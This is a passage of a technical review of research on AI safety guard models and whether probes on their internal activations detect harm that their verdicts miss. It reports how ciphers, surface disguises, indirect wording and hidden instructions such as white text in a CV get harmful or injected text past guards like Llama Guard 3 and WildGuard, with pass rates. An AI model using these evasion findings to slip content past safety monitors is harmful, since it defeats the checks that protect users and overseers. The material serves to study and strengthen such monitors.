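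Sawtell and colleagues also trained probes to sort the unsafe messages into SALAD's 65 categories, with "safe" as a 66th class. The best probe on the 8B guard reached a weighted F1 of 0.77, which can't come from recognising the source alone. About half the test texts are safe, so perfect performance on those contributes only 0.50, and the average F1 over the unsafe categories must be at least 0.54. The guard's activations therefore contain a lot of information about a message's topic. But so do those of the small Qwen model, on which a probe reached 0.73, and identifying a message's topic is different from identifying whether it is harmful.

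### Testing on unseen sources

Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, made the source shortcut harder to use by testing each probe only on datasets excluded from its training. The probes were trained to detect prompt injection, both direct (in the user's own message) and indirect (hidden in a document, an email or a tool's output). For each test, Narendra held out one dataset of attacks and one of harmless texts, then fitted a linear probe to 1,500 attacks and 1,500 harmless texts from the remaining datasets. The probe used the last token's activations at a single layer, between 50% and 80% of the way up the guard.

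The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of accuracy on attacks and accuracy on harmless texts. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard model.

| Guard | Direct: native | Direct: probe | Indirect: native | Indirect: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 91.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.0 | 84.3 | 50.3 | 90.8 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 62.8 | 92.4 |
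| WildGuard 7B | 80.0 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 90.7 |

The probes gain an average of 16.4 points across all eight comparisons. The average gain is 29 points for indirect attacks but under four points for direct attacks, where WildGuard's own verdict outperforms the probe.

The smaller figure is better evidence about underuse. Four of the six datasets of direct attacks, including BeaverTails and Do-Not-Answer, are collections of ordinary harmful requests, which developers train these guards to catch. Indirect injection is a different task. One of Narendra's examples is a job applicant's CV with hidden white text instructing an AI system to recommend the applicant, which arguably breaks none of Llama Guard 3's rules. Narendra concludes that the guards discard an internal signal when they give their verdicts. That may be true, but a guard that follows its policy should discard information that the policy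 doesn't cover.

The probes may also have learned a shortcut that works on unseen datasets. All the indirect attacks are embedded in external content such as documents and tool outputs, while the harmless texts are mostly user prompts, plus the Enron emails. No harmless dataset is a collection of tool outputs. A probe that had only learned to recognise tool outputs would therefore catch many attacks from a new dataset without detecting the hidden instruction.

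Narendra left every probe and guard at its default threshold. WildGuard's win on direct attacks may depend on this, because the probe it beat had an AUROC of 0.88 and might have come out ahead with a different threshold. Narendra reports no AUROC for the guards, arguing that they provide no comparable continuous score. For at least some guards, Narendra could have computed one from the verdict score, which would have shown how much of the gap a new threshold could close.

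### SIREN

Jiao and colleagues had less of a problem with sources because each of their seven benchmarks contains both harmful and harmless texts. Their classifier, SIREN, scored 87.1 on Llama Guard 3's activations. It first mean-pools the activations of the residual stream and the feed-forward network in each layer. A separate logistic probe then learns to predict harm from each layer's averages, with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives many weights to zero, and the large weights that remain show which activations help most.

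SIREN ranks the activations in each layer by absolute weight and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, usually between 60% and 90%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a share of 60% keeps 571 of 32,706 activations and a share of 90% keeps 4,214. Each layer also gets a weight based on its probe's F1 on validation data, $f_l$:

$$\alpha_l = \frac{f_l - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}.$$

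The best layer has a weight of 1, and the worst has a weight of 0, so it has no effect. SIREN multiplies the selected activations by their layer's weight, joins them into one vector and passes it to a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron). SIREN has about 14 million trainable parameters for a backbone with four billion parameters.

Jiao and colleagues mainly applied SIREN to the guards' backbones. In an appendix, they applied it to the guards themselves, which gives three average macro F1 scores for each pair of models.

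| Backbone and guard | Guard's native verdict | SIREN on the backbone | SIREN on the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.4 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0 | 86.3 | 87.1 |

The readout gap is 4.2 points for Qwen3Guard and 10.1 for Llama Guard 3. SIREN gets most of this improvement from a backbone with no guard training, and using the guard's own activations adds less than a point.

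SIREN's average advantage for Qwen3-4B depends heavily on one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, where SIREN on the backbone scores 91.2 and the guard scores 78.3. Without that benchmark, the average advantage falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. The guard's verdicts score higher than SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set. The gains for Llama 3.1 8B are more uniform, between 5 and 16 points on all seven benchmarks.

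### Labels from the same benchmarks

SIREN had an advantage over the guards because Jiao and colleagues trained it on 236,528 examples from the training splits of the seven benchmarks they tested it on, but used the guards as released. SIREN could therefore learn each benchmark's definition of harm from the labels, while the guards had to apply their developers' definitions, except where a developer had trained on the same data.

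A result from Sadhu and colleagues suggests how much such labels help. On the same seven benchmarks, a trained word-count classifier averaged 74.6 macro F1, just below the 77.0 that Jiao and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 8B. It scored higher than the guard on ToxicChat (75.7 against 72.2) and Aegis (71.9 against 67.1). The two papers may not have used identical test texts, so small differences mean little. Still, a classifier that only counts words can come close to an eight-billion-parameter guard if it is trained on labels from the benchmark it is tested on. SIREN's average of 87.1 is much higher than 74.6, so its activations must contain useful information beyond word counts. Finding out how the guard would do with the same labels would require an experiment that trains both methods on the same data.

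Training on the benchmarks may also explain SIREN's consistency. Its precision and recall are close on every benchmark, while those of the guards often diverge. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, for example, catches 95% of the harmful texts in SafeRLHF but only 63% of those in Aegis. Jiao and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models learn a universal concept of harm in pretraining, and that safety fine-tuning can add the biases of one policy. A simpler explanation is that SIREN saw labelled examples from every benchmark, so if texts from SafeRLHF and Aegis look different, it could have learned to be stricter with one than with the other. Results on a new benchmark can distinguish between these explanations, since both are consistent with good balance on the seven training benchmarks.

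### New benchmarks and an audit

Jiao and colleagues address the worry about training data by testing SIREN on Think, a benchmark it was not trained on. The Qwen team built Think by giving harmful prompts to three reasoning models and having annotators mark where the models' written reasoning became unsafe. At the 8B size, SIREN using the backbone's activations scored an average of 11.2 F1 points higher than the guard. This is good evidence that SIREN learned more than the quirks of its seven training benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that guards underuse their own representations, because the activations came from the backbone and the guards' developers may not have designed them for reasoning traces.

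SIREN also caught more unsafe reasoning traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of the guard that checks text as a model writes it. That comparison measures recall on unsafe traces only, so a detector that flags more traces, safe or unsafe, will score higher.

SIREN may be such a detector. When Sadhu and colleagues ran it on harmless prompts, it flagged 84% of those in XSTest and 41% of ordinary instructions, compared with 6% and 0.1% for Qwen3Guard 8B. On the seven benchmarks from its own training, SIREN averaged 72.3 macro F1, below both the word-count classifier's 74.6 and Qwen3Guard 8B's 84.4.

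This result is hard to reconcile with the scores of about 86 that Jiao and colleagues report, and the audit may be partly at fault. Its figure for Qwen3Guard 8B looks right, since Jiao and colleagues measured 83.4 for the 4B version. But it gives Llama Guard 3 1B a score of 34.9, compared with 70.7 in the SIREN paper. That is close to the macro F1 of 33 that a guard would get on a balanced benchmark if it never flagged anything, and in the audit Llama Guard flagged none of the harmless prompts. An error in reading its verdicts could produce this pattern. Sadhu and colleagues ran SIREN on a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and SIREN's scores would also be lower if its weights had been trained on a different model. The 72.3 is therefore a good reason to replicate SIREN, but it doesn't refute the original results.

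The audit also tested SIREN on the regulatory compliance cases, which differ greatly from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.697, well below those of Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard. A small neural network trained on the same backbone's activations for labelled compliance cases reached 0.966. If SIREN was running correctly, the activations contained enough information to separate most violations from compliant cases, but a classifier trained on other kinds of harm couldn't use it. A probe's high score depends on labels from the right task as well as on the model's activations.

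### One linear probe on one layer

SIREN's advantage over Qwen3Guard doesn't extend to simpler probes. The best linear probe on a single layer of Qwen3-4B averaged about 79, four points below Qwen3Guard's 83.4. If the guard's activations helped a linear probe as little as they helped SIREN, a linear probe on the guard would also score below the guard's own verdicts. So for this guard, the only evidence of a gap comes from a classifier that uses a neural network to combine many layers.

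In Jiao and colleagues' ablations of SIREN on two smaller backbones, weighting all layers equally lowered performance by 1.3 points, and keeping every activation instead of only the selected ones lowered it by at most 0.7. Most of SIREN's eight-point lead over the best single-layer probe must therefore come from combining layers, from the neural network, or from both. All the ablations kept the neural network, so they don't show how well a linear classifier on all layers would do.

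Results for Aegis 2.0, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless texts, also show little or no advantage for a single linear probe. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a public collection of probe files on Hugging Face, includes probes trained on this benchmark for Qwen3Guard 4B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B. The second is an Alibaba guard that, according to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), writes structured risk predictions instead of a bare label. The collection's tables give scores for general-purpose models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, the pretrained version of Qwen3Guard 4B's backbone. A linear probe on that model scored an F1 of 0.84 for the harmful class. One run selected the last layer and another selected layer 26 of 36, with almost the same result.

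The guards' native verdicts are about as good as the probes'. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which uses both guards as baselines for a new one, reports F1 scores on Aegis 2.0 of 0.86 for prompts and 0.83 for responses with Qwen3Guard 4B, and 0.85 and 0.78 with YuFeng-XGuard 8B. In macro F1, the probe on Qwen3-4B-Base scores 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues measured 0.825 for Qwen3Guard 4B. The test sets may differ, but a gap as large as the 25 points that Sawtell and colleagues found for Llama Guard 3 8B would still be visible.

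The same collection shows that probes can have bad thresholds too. On a Russian version of Aegis, the macro F1 of a probe on Google's Gemma 2 2B falls from 0.81 to 0.46, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, falls only from 0.93 to 0.89. The probe still ranks the Russian texts well, but the threshold it learned on English doesn't suit them.

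Some of the files are more directly relevant to underuse because they contain probes that use a guard's activations to predict whether its verdict on a text is a correct alarm, a false alarm, a correct pass or a miss. If such a probe could identify misses in new texts, the activations would contain information about the guard's mistakes.

Matched pairs are another way to stop a probe from relying on the source or the topic. On the pairs of agent transcripts that Jiao and Anderson used, linear probes on internal activations separated unsafe tool use from safe, while a guard's written output didn't. The probes worked best in the middle layers.

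## Harm that can be decoded and harm the guard uses

Even when a probe separates matched pairs, the guard's verdict may not draw on the same information. Jiao and Anderson used 180 pairs of transcripts that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. The unsafe version lacked details such as what the tool's parameters meant. The verdict scores of three guards ranked these pairs no better than chance, but directions in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of them correctly. The damaged description alone doesn't explain this result. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, a direction in Qwen3-4B ranked the edited transcript higher only 54% of the time, compared with 98% for edits to the called tool.

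Jiao and Anderson point out that a guard's output can't show whether the guard never classifies the tool use as unsafe or does so internally without this appearing in its output. The probe is weaker evidence on this question than it seems, because it shows only that some classifier can separate the transcripts, and the guard may contain nothing that works like that classifier.

### Decodable, accessible and used

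Information about harm is decodable if a given kind of probe can recover it from the guard's activations. It is accessible to the verdict if it is at a layer and position from which later steps could carry it to the verdict. The guard uses it if changing it would change the verdict, or at least the verdict score.

A probe can decode information that is inaccessible to the guard when it produces its verdict. In a guard's last layer, only the vector at the verdict position affects the verdict, so a probe that averages over every position in that layer is mostly reading activations that have no effect on the verdict. The same information may have been accessible one layer earlier, when attention could still bring it to the verdict position, but the probe's score doesn't show whether it was.

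Information can also be accessible but unused. In the toy example, the guard's verdict score is the first of two coordinates. The second coordinate alone ranks harmful texts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.88. The output layer could have given it weight but gives it none, so setting it to zero in all eight texts leaves every verdict unchanged.

### What a probe's accuracy can show

A probe's accuracy partly reflects the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with activations from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could only get the labels right by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the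 real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was much better at memorising the control task but barely more accurate on the real one. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

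Memorising works in this experiment because the same words appear again in the test sentences, whereas whole prompts rarely recur. Harm is usually a property of a whole text, and Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language.

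A better control for harm might randomise labels while keeping the shortcut a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC is higher than the control's by 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

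The equivalent control for a harm probe would be to shuffle labels within each dataset. In the experiment by Sawtell and colleagues, every unsafe text came from SALAD and every safe one from LMSYS, so that shuffle would change no labels. The control probe would be identical to the real one, and the real probe's selectivity would be zero.

Belinkov's more basic criticism is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, without using the model's original task. A good score therefore shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not that the model uses it. In one experiment he reviews, researchers trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. Probes could still predict the property, even though it was useless for the task. A guard is even more likely to contain unused information, because its backbone was trained to predict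 all kinds of text.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared three models that aren't guards: Llama 3 8B and two versions of it with different safety training. The models differed in how safe their outputs were, but linear probes could easily tell harmful prompts from benign ones in all three. The paper concludes only that training preserved the distinction between these two sets of prompts. It doesn't claim to have found a harm detector that controls the responses, partly because the two sets came from different datasets.

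### Removing information and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes. If $\hat{u}$ is a direction of length 1 in the activations, this replaces each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u},$$

which leaves nothing along $\hat{u}$ and everything else as it was. Removing one direction may not be enough, because the same property can often be predicted from others. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore fitted a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, fitted another, and continued until no linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common class.

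They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Before any removal, its word prediction was 94% accurate. The table shows the effect of removing six linguistic properties, with all accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
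| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could predict where phrases begin and end much better than guessing, but removing this information didn't reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Coarse parts of speech were only slightly easier to decode, yet removing them lowered that accuracy by 32 points, compared with about four points for removing random directions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removal.

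The random control matters most in the first row. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties BERT uses, but BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger.

Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct value of the property and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties, so the loss of the property itself was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

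A lack of effect is harder to interpret. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in layers before the removal, or a non-linear version of the information may have survived. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, has a similar weakness if researchers patch one place at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measured interactions between pairs of places in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible when both places were patched together than when each was patched alone.

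In a guard's last layer, ignoring the final rescaling, removing $\hat{u}$ changes the verdict score by $-(w \cdot \hat{u})(h \cdot \hat{u})$, where $w = w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}$, so the score doesn't change if $\hat{u}$ is at right angles to $w$. Jiao and Anderson found that in the last layer of their three guards, the direction for unsafe tool use was about as closely aligned with $w$ as a random direction would be, while the direction for harmful content was much more closely aligned. They call this a geometric description, not a causal explanation. It also adds little to the finding that the verdict scores were at chance, because the direction is the average difference between unsafe and safe transcripts and can only align with $w$ if the two groups' average verdict scores differ.

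### Two ways to miss a disguised prompt

A guard may let a harmful text through because it didn't represent the harm, or because it did but failed to act on it. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these failures in Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B, using harmful requests disguised to get past a guard. They argue that the two failures need opposite remedies. More training on verdicts can teach a guard to act on content it already represents, but it can't help if the content never appears in the activations.

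The experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. All 200 were disguised in 19 ways: 12 codes and ciphers, two changes of order and five surface changes to the characters. Each began with the same plain-text notice that the request was encoded.

Zhang and colleagues fitted logistic probes to the guards' activations on the original, undisguised requests, then applied them unchanged to the disguised ones. A probe refitted on disguised text could succeed by using any difference between the two sets of requests, even if the guard hadn't represented their meaning. A probe fitted on plain text is more likely to depend on activations that resemble those for readable harmful requests. The team fitted one probe for each of 32 layers at two positions, the end of the request and the end of the whole template, and used the best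 of the 64 for each disguise. They read the guard's verdict from the logits in the same run. Combining the probe's result with the guard's verdict gives four possible outcomes.

| | Guard's verdict is harmful | Guard's verdict is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | Blocked on content | Decoded but not blocked |
| Probe doesn't detect harm | Blocked without decoding | Never decoded |

"Decoded but not blocked" is the failure to act, and "never decoded" is the failure to represent. Zhang and colleagues call the result unmeasured if the probe isn't reliable for a disguise. The names slightly overstate what the experiment can show. For example, a request counts as "blocked on content" if the probe detects harm and the guard blocks it, even though the guard could have blocked it for another reason.

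### Which of the 19 conditions survive

Most of the work was deciding when to trust the probe. The table shows how many of the 19 disguises, or conditions, passed each successive control.

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Free permutation | 17 | 12 |
| Length-matched permutation | 6 | 7 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 |
| Item-level holdout | 3 | 4 |

The free permutation test is a standard check for whether a result could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the disguised requests 200 times and recorded the best AUROC among the 64 probes each time. A condition passed if its best AUROC with the real labels was higher than nearly all of the 200 shuffled ones. Using the best of the 64 probes for each shuffle accounts for the search across layers.

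Shuffling the labels freely also breaks any link between harm and length. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.65. The disguises preserve this difference, so a probe could pass the free test by detecting length. In the length-matched test, Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, which kept the link. This test removed 11 of Llama Guard's 17 conditions and 5 of WildGuard's 12.

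The control floor relies on the guards' backbones. The guards can't write out a disguised request in plain text because their templates allow only verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues asked general-purpose models from the same families. Llama 3.1 8B couldn't recover any requests in 12 of the conditions, and Mistral 7B couldn't in 14. If the guards inherited these limits, at most seven conditions for Llama Guard and five for WildGuard could be real cases of decoding. In that case, the free permutation test would have passed at least ten false positives for Llama Guard and seven for WildGuard.

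Zhang and colleagues used the undecodable conditions to measure how well a probe scores when there is supposedly nothing to decode. They set the floor at the average AUROC for these conditions plus two standard deviations. By the end of the analysis, the floor was 0.707 for Llama Guard and 0.661 for WildGuard, well above chance. It removed every remaining undecodable condition, but they acknowledge that this is partly by construction, because those conditions define the floor.

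In the false positives, the probe flagged most requests as harmful, but the guard blocked none. In the first analysis, Llama Guard appeared to decode 77 of 100 harmful requests in one cipher and let all of them through. The study was originally built around this result. But Llama 3.1 8B couldn't recover any requests in that cipher, so the probe was probably picking up surface features. Three conditions for WildGuard showed the same pattern, with 66 to 76 requests apparently decoded.

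This pattern is expected because the share of requests that are decoded but not blocked is roughly the probe's detection rate multiplied by the share the guard lets through. When the guard blocks 90% of requests, only about a tenth of the probe's false detections are counted as underuse, but all of them are counted when it blocks nothing. An unreliable probe therefore produces the strongest apparent evidence of underuse on the texts the guard is least likely to have interpreted correctly.

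### How a probe can recognise a prompt

The last control in the table addresses memorisation. The probe's training data contained no disguised text, but it included the plain version of every test request. With only 200 requests to learn, the probe could fit all their labels. If a request produced similar activations in its plain and disguised versions, the probe could then output the memorised label without detecting anything that harmful requests have in common.

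Zhang and colleagues split the requests in half, fitted the probe on the plain versions of one half, and tested it on the disguised versions of the other. They repeated this with 200 random splits. The highest AUROC, for a surface disguise in Llama Guard, fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

Part of a drop like this could come from training on half as much data. To rule that out, Zhang and colleagues tested each probe on disguised versions of the requests it had been trained on. For seven combinations of guard and surface disguise, AUROC was 0.147 to 0.238 higher on these familiar requests than on new ones. For the undecodable conditions, the difference was at most 0.048, because the disguised versions no longer resembled the originals closely enough for memorisation to help. The control floor did not reveal the problem because it was based on the conditions where memorisation helps least.

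The original AUROC of 0.985 on disguised text was suspiciously high. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested probes on different plain requests, the AUROC at the same layer and position was 0.935. Disguised text shouldn't be easier for a probe to classify than plain text, so the higher score suggested that the answers had leaked into the probe's training data.

Item memory isn't evidence that the guard failed to read the text. The probe could recognise a disguised request only if something that identifies it survived the disguise, and the guard reading the text is one way that could happen. But a useful probe has to detect harm in new requests, which is very different from recognising 100 known ones.

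The holdout excluded one Llama Guard condition, whose AUROC of 0.706 was just below the floor of 0.707. That AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the random splits, so the result is better described as unclear than as a failure.

### What is left of the failure to act

All of these controls apply to the probe. Zhang and colleagues added another for the verdict, because a guard might block a disguised request only because it is introduced as encoded. They measured how often the guard blocked harmless plain text placed after the same introduction. For one surface disguise, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless requests but only 25 of 100 disguised harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues dropped that condition, which had shown the largest remaining failure, with 56 in 100 requests apparently decoded but not blocked.

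This left three conditions for each guard: the same two surface disguises and a change of word order. The word-order change serves as a comparison because it leaves the words intact. Zhang and colleagues report a failure to act for only one of the surface disguises. Under that disguise, about 8 in 100 harmful requests for Llama Guard and 7 in 100 for WildGuard were decodable as harmful but still passed. Before the item-level holdout, the figures were 17 and 23. For the other surface disguise, the range across random splits included zero.

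Zero may be too low a baseline, though. A request counted as decoded if its probe score was higher than 75% of the scores for harmless requests under the same disguise, so the probe also flags a quarter of harmless requests. If the harmful requests that got past the guard had the same spread of probe scores as harmless ones, about a quarter of them would still count as decoded. The last column of the table shows how many that would be, calculated from the guards' block rates. All figures are per 100 harmful requests.

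| Guard and disguise | Passed by the guard | Decoded but not blocked | Expected from false detections alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, first surface disguise | 17 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, second surface disguise | 8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, word order | 35 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard, first surface disguise | 29 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard, second surface disguise | 25 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
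| WildGuard, word order | 27 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

WildGuard's 6.8 is no higher than false detections alone would produce. Llama Guard's 8.1 is nearly twice the expected number, but it varied from 2 to 16 across the random splits. Zhang and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because a probe that can't rely on memory will miss some harm that the guard represents. This is reasonable, but the counts can't separate harm the probe missed from harm it falsely detected.

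Harm is still decodable from the disguised requests as a group. On the first surface disguise, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.77 for both guards, and both guards blocked most of the harmful requests. It is unclear from the counts whether harm was decodable from the harmful requests that got through. In four of the six rows, the probe flagged those requests no more often than harmless ones, so the guard and the probe may have been missing the same requests.

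Zhang and colleagues also found little sign that the guards block text just for looking encoded. In all six combinations in the table, the guards blocked at most 1 in 100 harmful requests without decoding them. This result is less reliable than the others because it comes from a probe trained on the requests in plain text, with a threshold low enough to count half of harmless requests as decoded. With the holdout and the usual threshold, the figure was between 7 and 26 in 100.

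### Why unmeasured doesn't mean unread

For the codes and ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful requests, and the probes gave no reliable reading. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude from this that the guards couldn't read the requests, because the probe is linear and uses only one layer and position at a time. A guard could represent the content non-linearly, spread it over many tokens, or hold it somewhere the probes didn't cover.

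The backbones cannot recover most of these requests, which makes it more likely that the guards cannot read them. But writing out a whole decoded request is harder than representing its topic, such as weapons. Zhang and colleagues use the backbones' failures only to set the control floor, where a mistake would be relatively harmless. If a guard can read some of those conditions, the floor is too high, and the study would discard real cases of decoding instead of reporting false ones.

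Block rates also don't show why a guard misses harmful requests. On one surface disguise, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none. WildGuard may have been unable to interpret the disguised text, or it may have interpreted it and still let the requests through. The probe's results failed the controls for both guards, so the cause remains unknown.

### The missing ablation

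Zhang and colleagues say the immediate next step is an ablation, which would remove the probe's direction from the guard's activations to see whether the verdict changes. Without that test, even their best-supported case shows only that harm was decodable and that the guard's verdict was "safe". The guard might have been unable to use that information in its verdict.

A natural starting point is the requests that the guard blocks. If removing the direction lowers the verdict score much more than removing a random direction does, the guard uses the direction to reach its verdict on those requests. Requests that got through are already labelled "safe", so the test has to measure changes in the score instead. If the score falls there too, the guard used the information, but other evidence outweighed it or the score did not reach the threshold for blocking. If the score doesn't change, the guard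 did not use information on those requests that it uses on others. Only then would "represented but not acted on" be fully accurate.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published this test for either guard. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports the nearest result in a related text model. Removing a harm direction from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B substantially reduced its refusal rate, which was initially 94.5%. Llama Guard 3 8B comes from the same family, but refusing a request and labelling it are different tasks.

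Models that read both images and text provide a closer parallel to a guard's verdict. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three general-purpose models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether combinations of an image and a request were safe. They built pairs that differed in one word or one small region of the image, such as a traffic light that had turned red. For the image pairs, they also asked whether the model could see the change. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it answered the question about the change correctly.

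For pairs that the models judged correctly, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues copied activations from the safe run into the unsafe one. Copying the vector at the last position had almost no effect in early layers, but from a layer between 54% and 70% of the way up, it restored the "safe" verdict almost completely. They then removed a single direction, the average difference between safe and unsafe inputs, from the five layers around that point. This left at most 28% of the difference between the two verdict scores, while removing random directions left at least 92%. The models therefore used that direction to reach their verdicts, even though it was almost at right angles to the one the output layer uses. Later layers must have converted one into the other.

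When a model judged a hazardous image safe, the vectors for the changed region carried the usual hazard signal. The vectors for the text after the image, which normally pass this signal on to the last position, carried only 9% to 20% of the usual amount, compared with 75% to 85% when the question was about what the image showed. The position that produced the verdict had received very little of the hazard information, even though a probe on the image region would have found it. Saying that the model represented the danger and failed to act on it leaves this out. Strengthening the attention from the text to the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while adjusting the threshold and three other methods recovered at most 18.

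These were general-purpose models following an instruction. A guard fine-tuned on verdicts might lose information at a different step or not at all. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows that it is possible to intervene inside a guard. Adding a direction for blunt wording to Qwen3Guard's activations made it flag many more requests, although the text hadn't changed.

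## Cases where the internal reading fails along with the verdict

A probe can improve on a guard's verdict only if the activations separate harmful texts from harmless ones better than the verdict does. They seem not to for some texts, such as harmful requests that imply their aim instead of stating it. On these requests, the internal signs of harm in at least two guards weaken along with the verdict score, and a probe that relies on those signs misses many of the requests that the guard misses.

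### Harmful requests in indirect wording

Karne measured this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote them so that each had three levels of explicitness: an indirect version that implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly, and a blunt version that softens nothing. All three versions ask for the same thing. Two language models checked this for every request, and two people reviewed 100 requests each, with one agreeing for 97% of them and the other for 100%.

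Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of requests each guard flagged at this recalibrated threshold. The last column covers only the 340 indirect requests that Gemma 4 31B, a Google chat model, answered at least once in eight attempts. The last guard, from OpenAI, reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict.

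| Guard | Blunt | Direct | Indirect | Indirect and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94 | 77 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99 | 89 | 40 | 26 |
| WildGuard 7B | 99 | 88 | 54 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76 | 74 | 59 | 55 |

Gemma's answers suggest that the indirect requests weren't simply milder versions that warranted fewer flags. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request.

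A looser threshold helps some guards much more than others. When Karne allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the number of those 344 requests that WildGuard missed fell from 177 to 39, while the number Llama Guard 3 missed fell only from 321 to 272. Llama Guard 3 improved less because it ranks indirect requests poorly. Its AUROC for separating harmful requests from harmless prompts is 0.99 when the requests are blunt and 0.70 when they are indirect.

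### Harm readings inside two guards

Karne also looked for signs of harm in the activations of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. For each guard, Karne averaged the activations just before the verdict over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for harm. A request's harm reading is how far its activations lie along this direction in a band of middle layers. The table compares the percentage of indirect requests that the reading and the verdict flag, each with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

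| Guard | Answered: reading | Answered: verdict | Refused: reading | Refused: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3 | 4 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13 | 26 | 40 | 55 |

In Llama Guard 3, the reading catches almost exactly as many requests as the verdict, so replacing the verdict with the reading would gain nothing. The average reading for answered indirect requests was 0.80, below the threshold of 2.89 (both in standard deviations of the readings for harmless prompts).

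In Qwen3Guard, the reading's catch rate is about 14 points lower than the verdict's. The guard must therefore be using information that the reading misses, so a low reading doesn't show that the activations contain no sign of harm. The reading is a crude probe because it relies on a difference between two averages, which ignores how activations vary within each class. Karne's reference prompts also weren't chosen to cover indirect requests.

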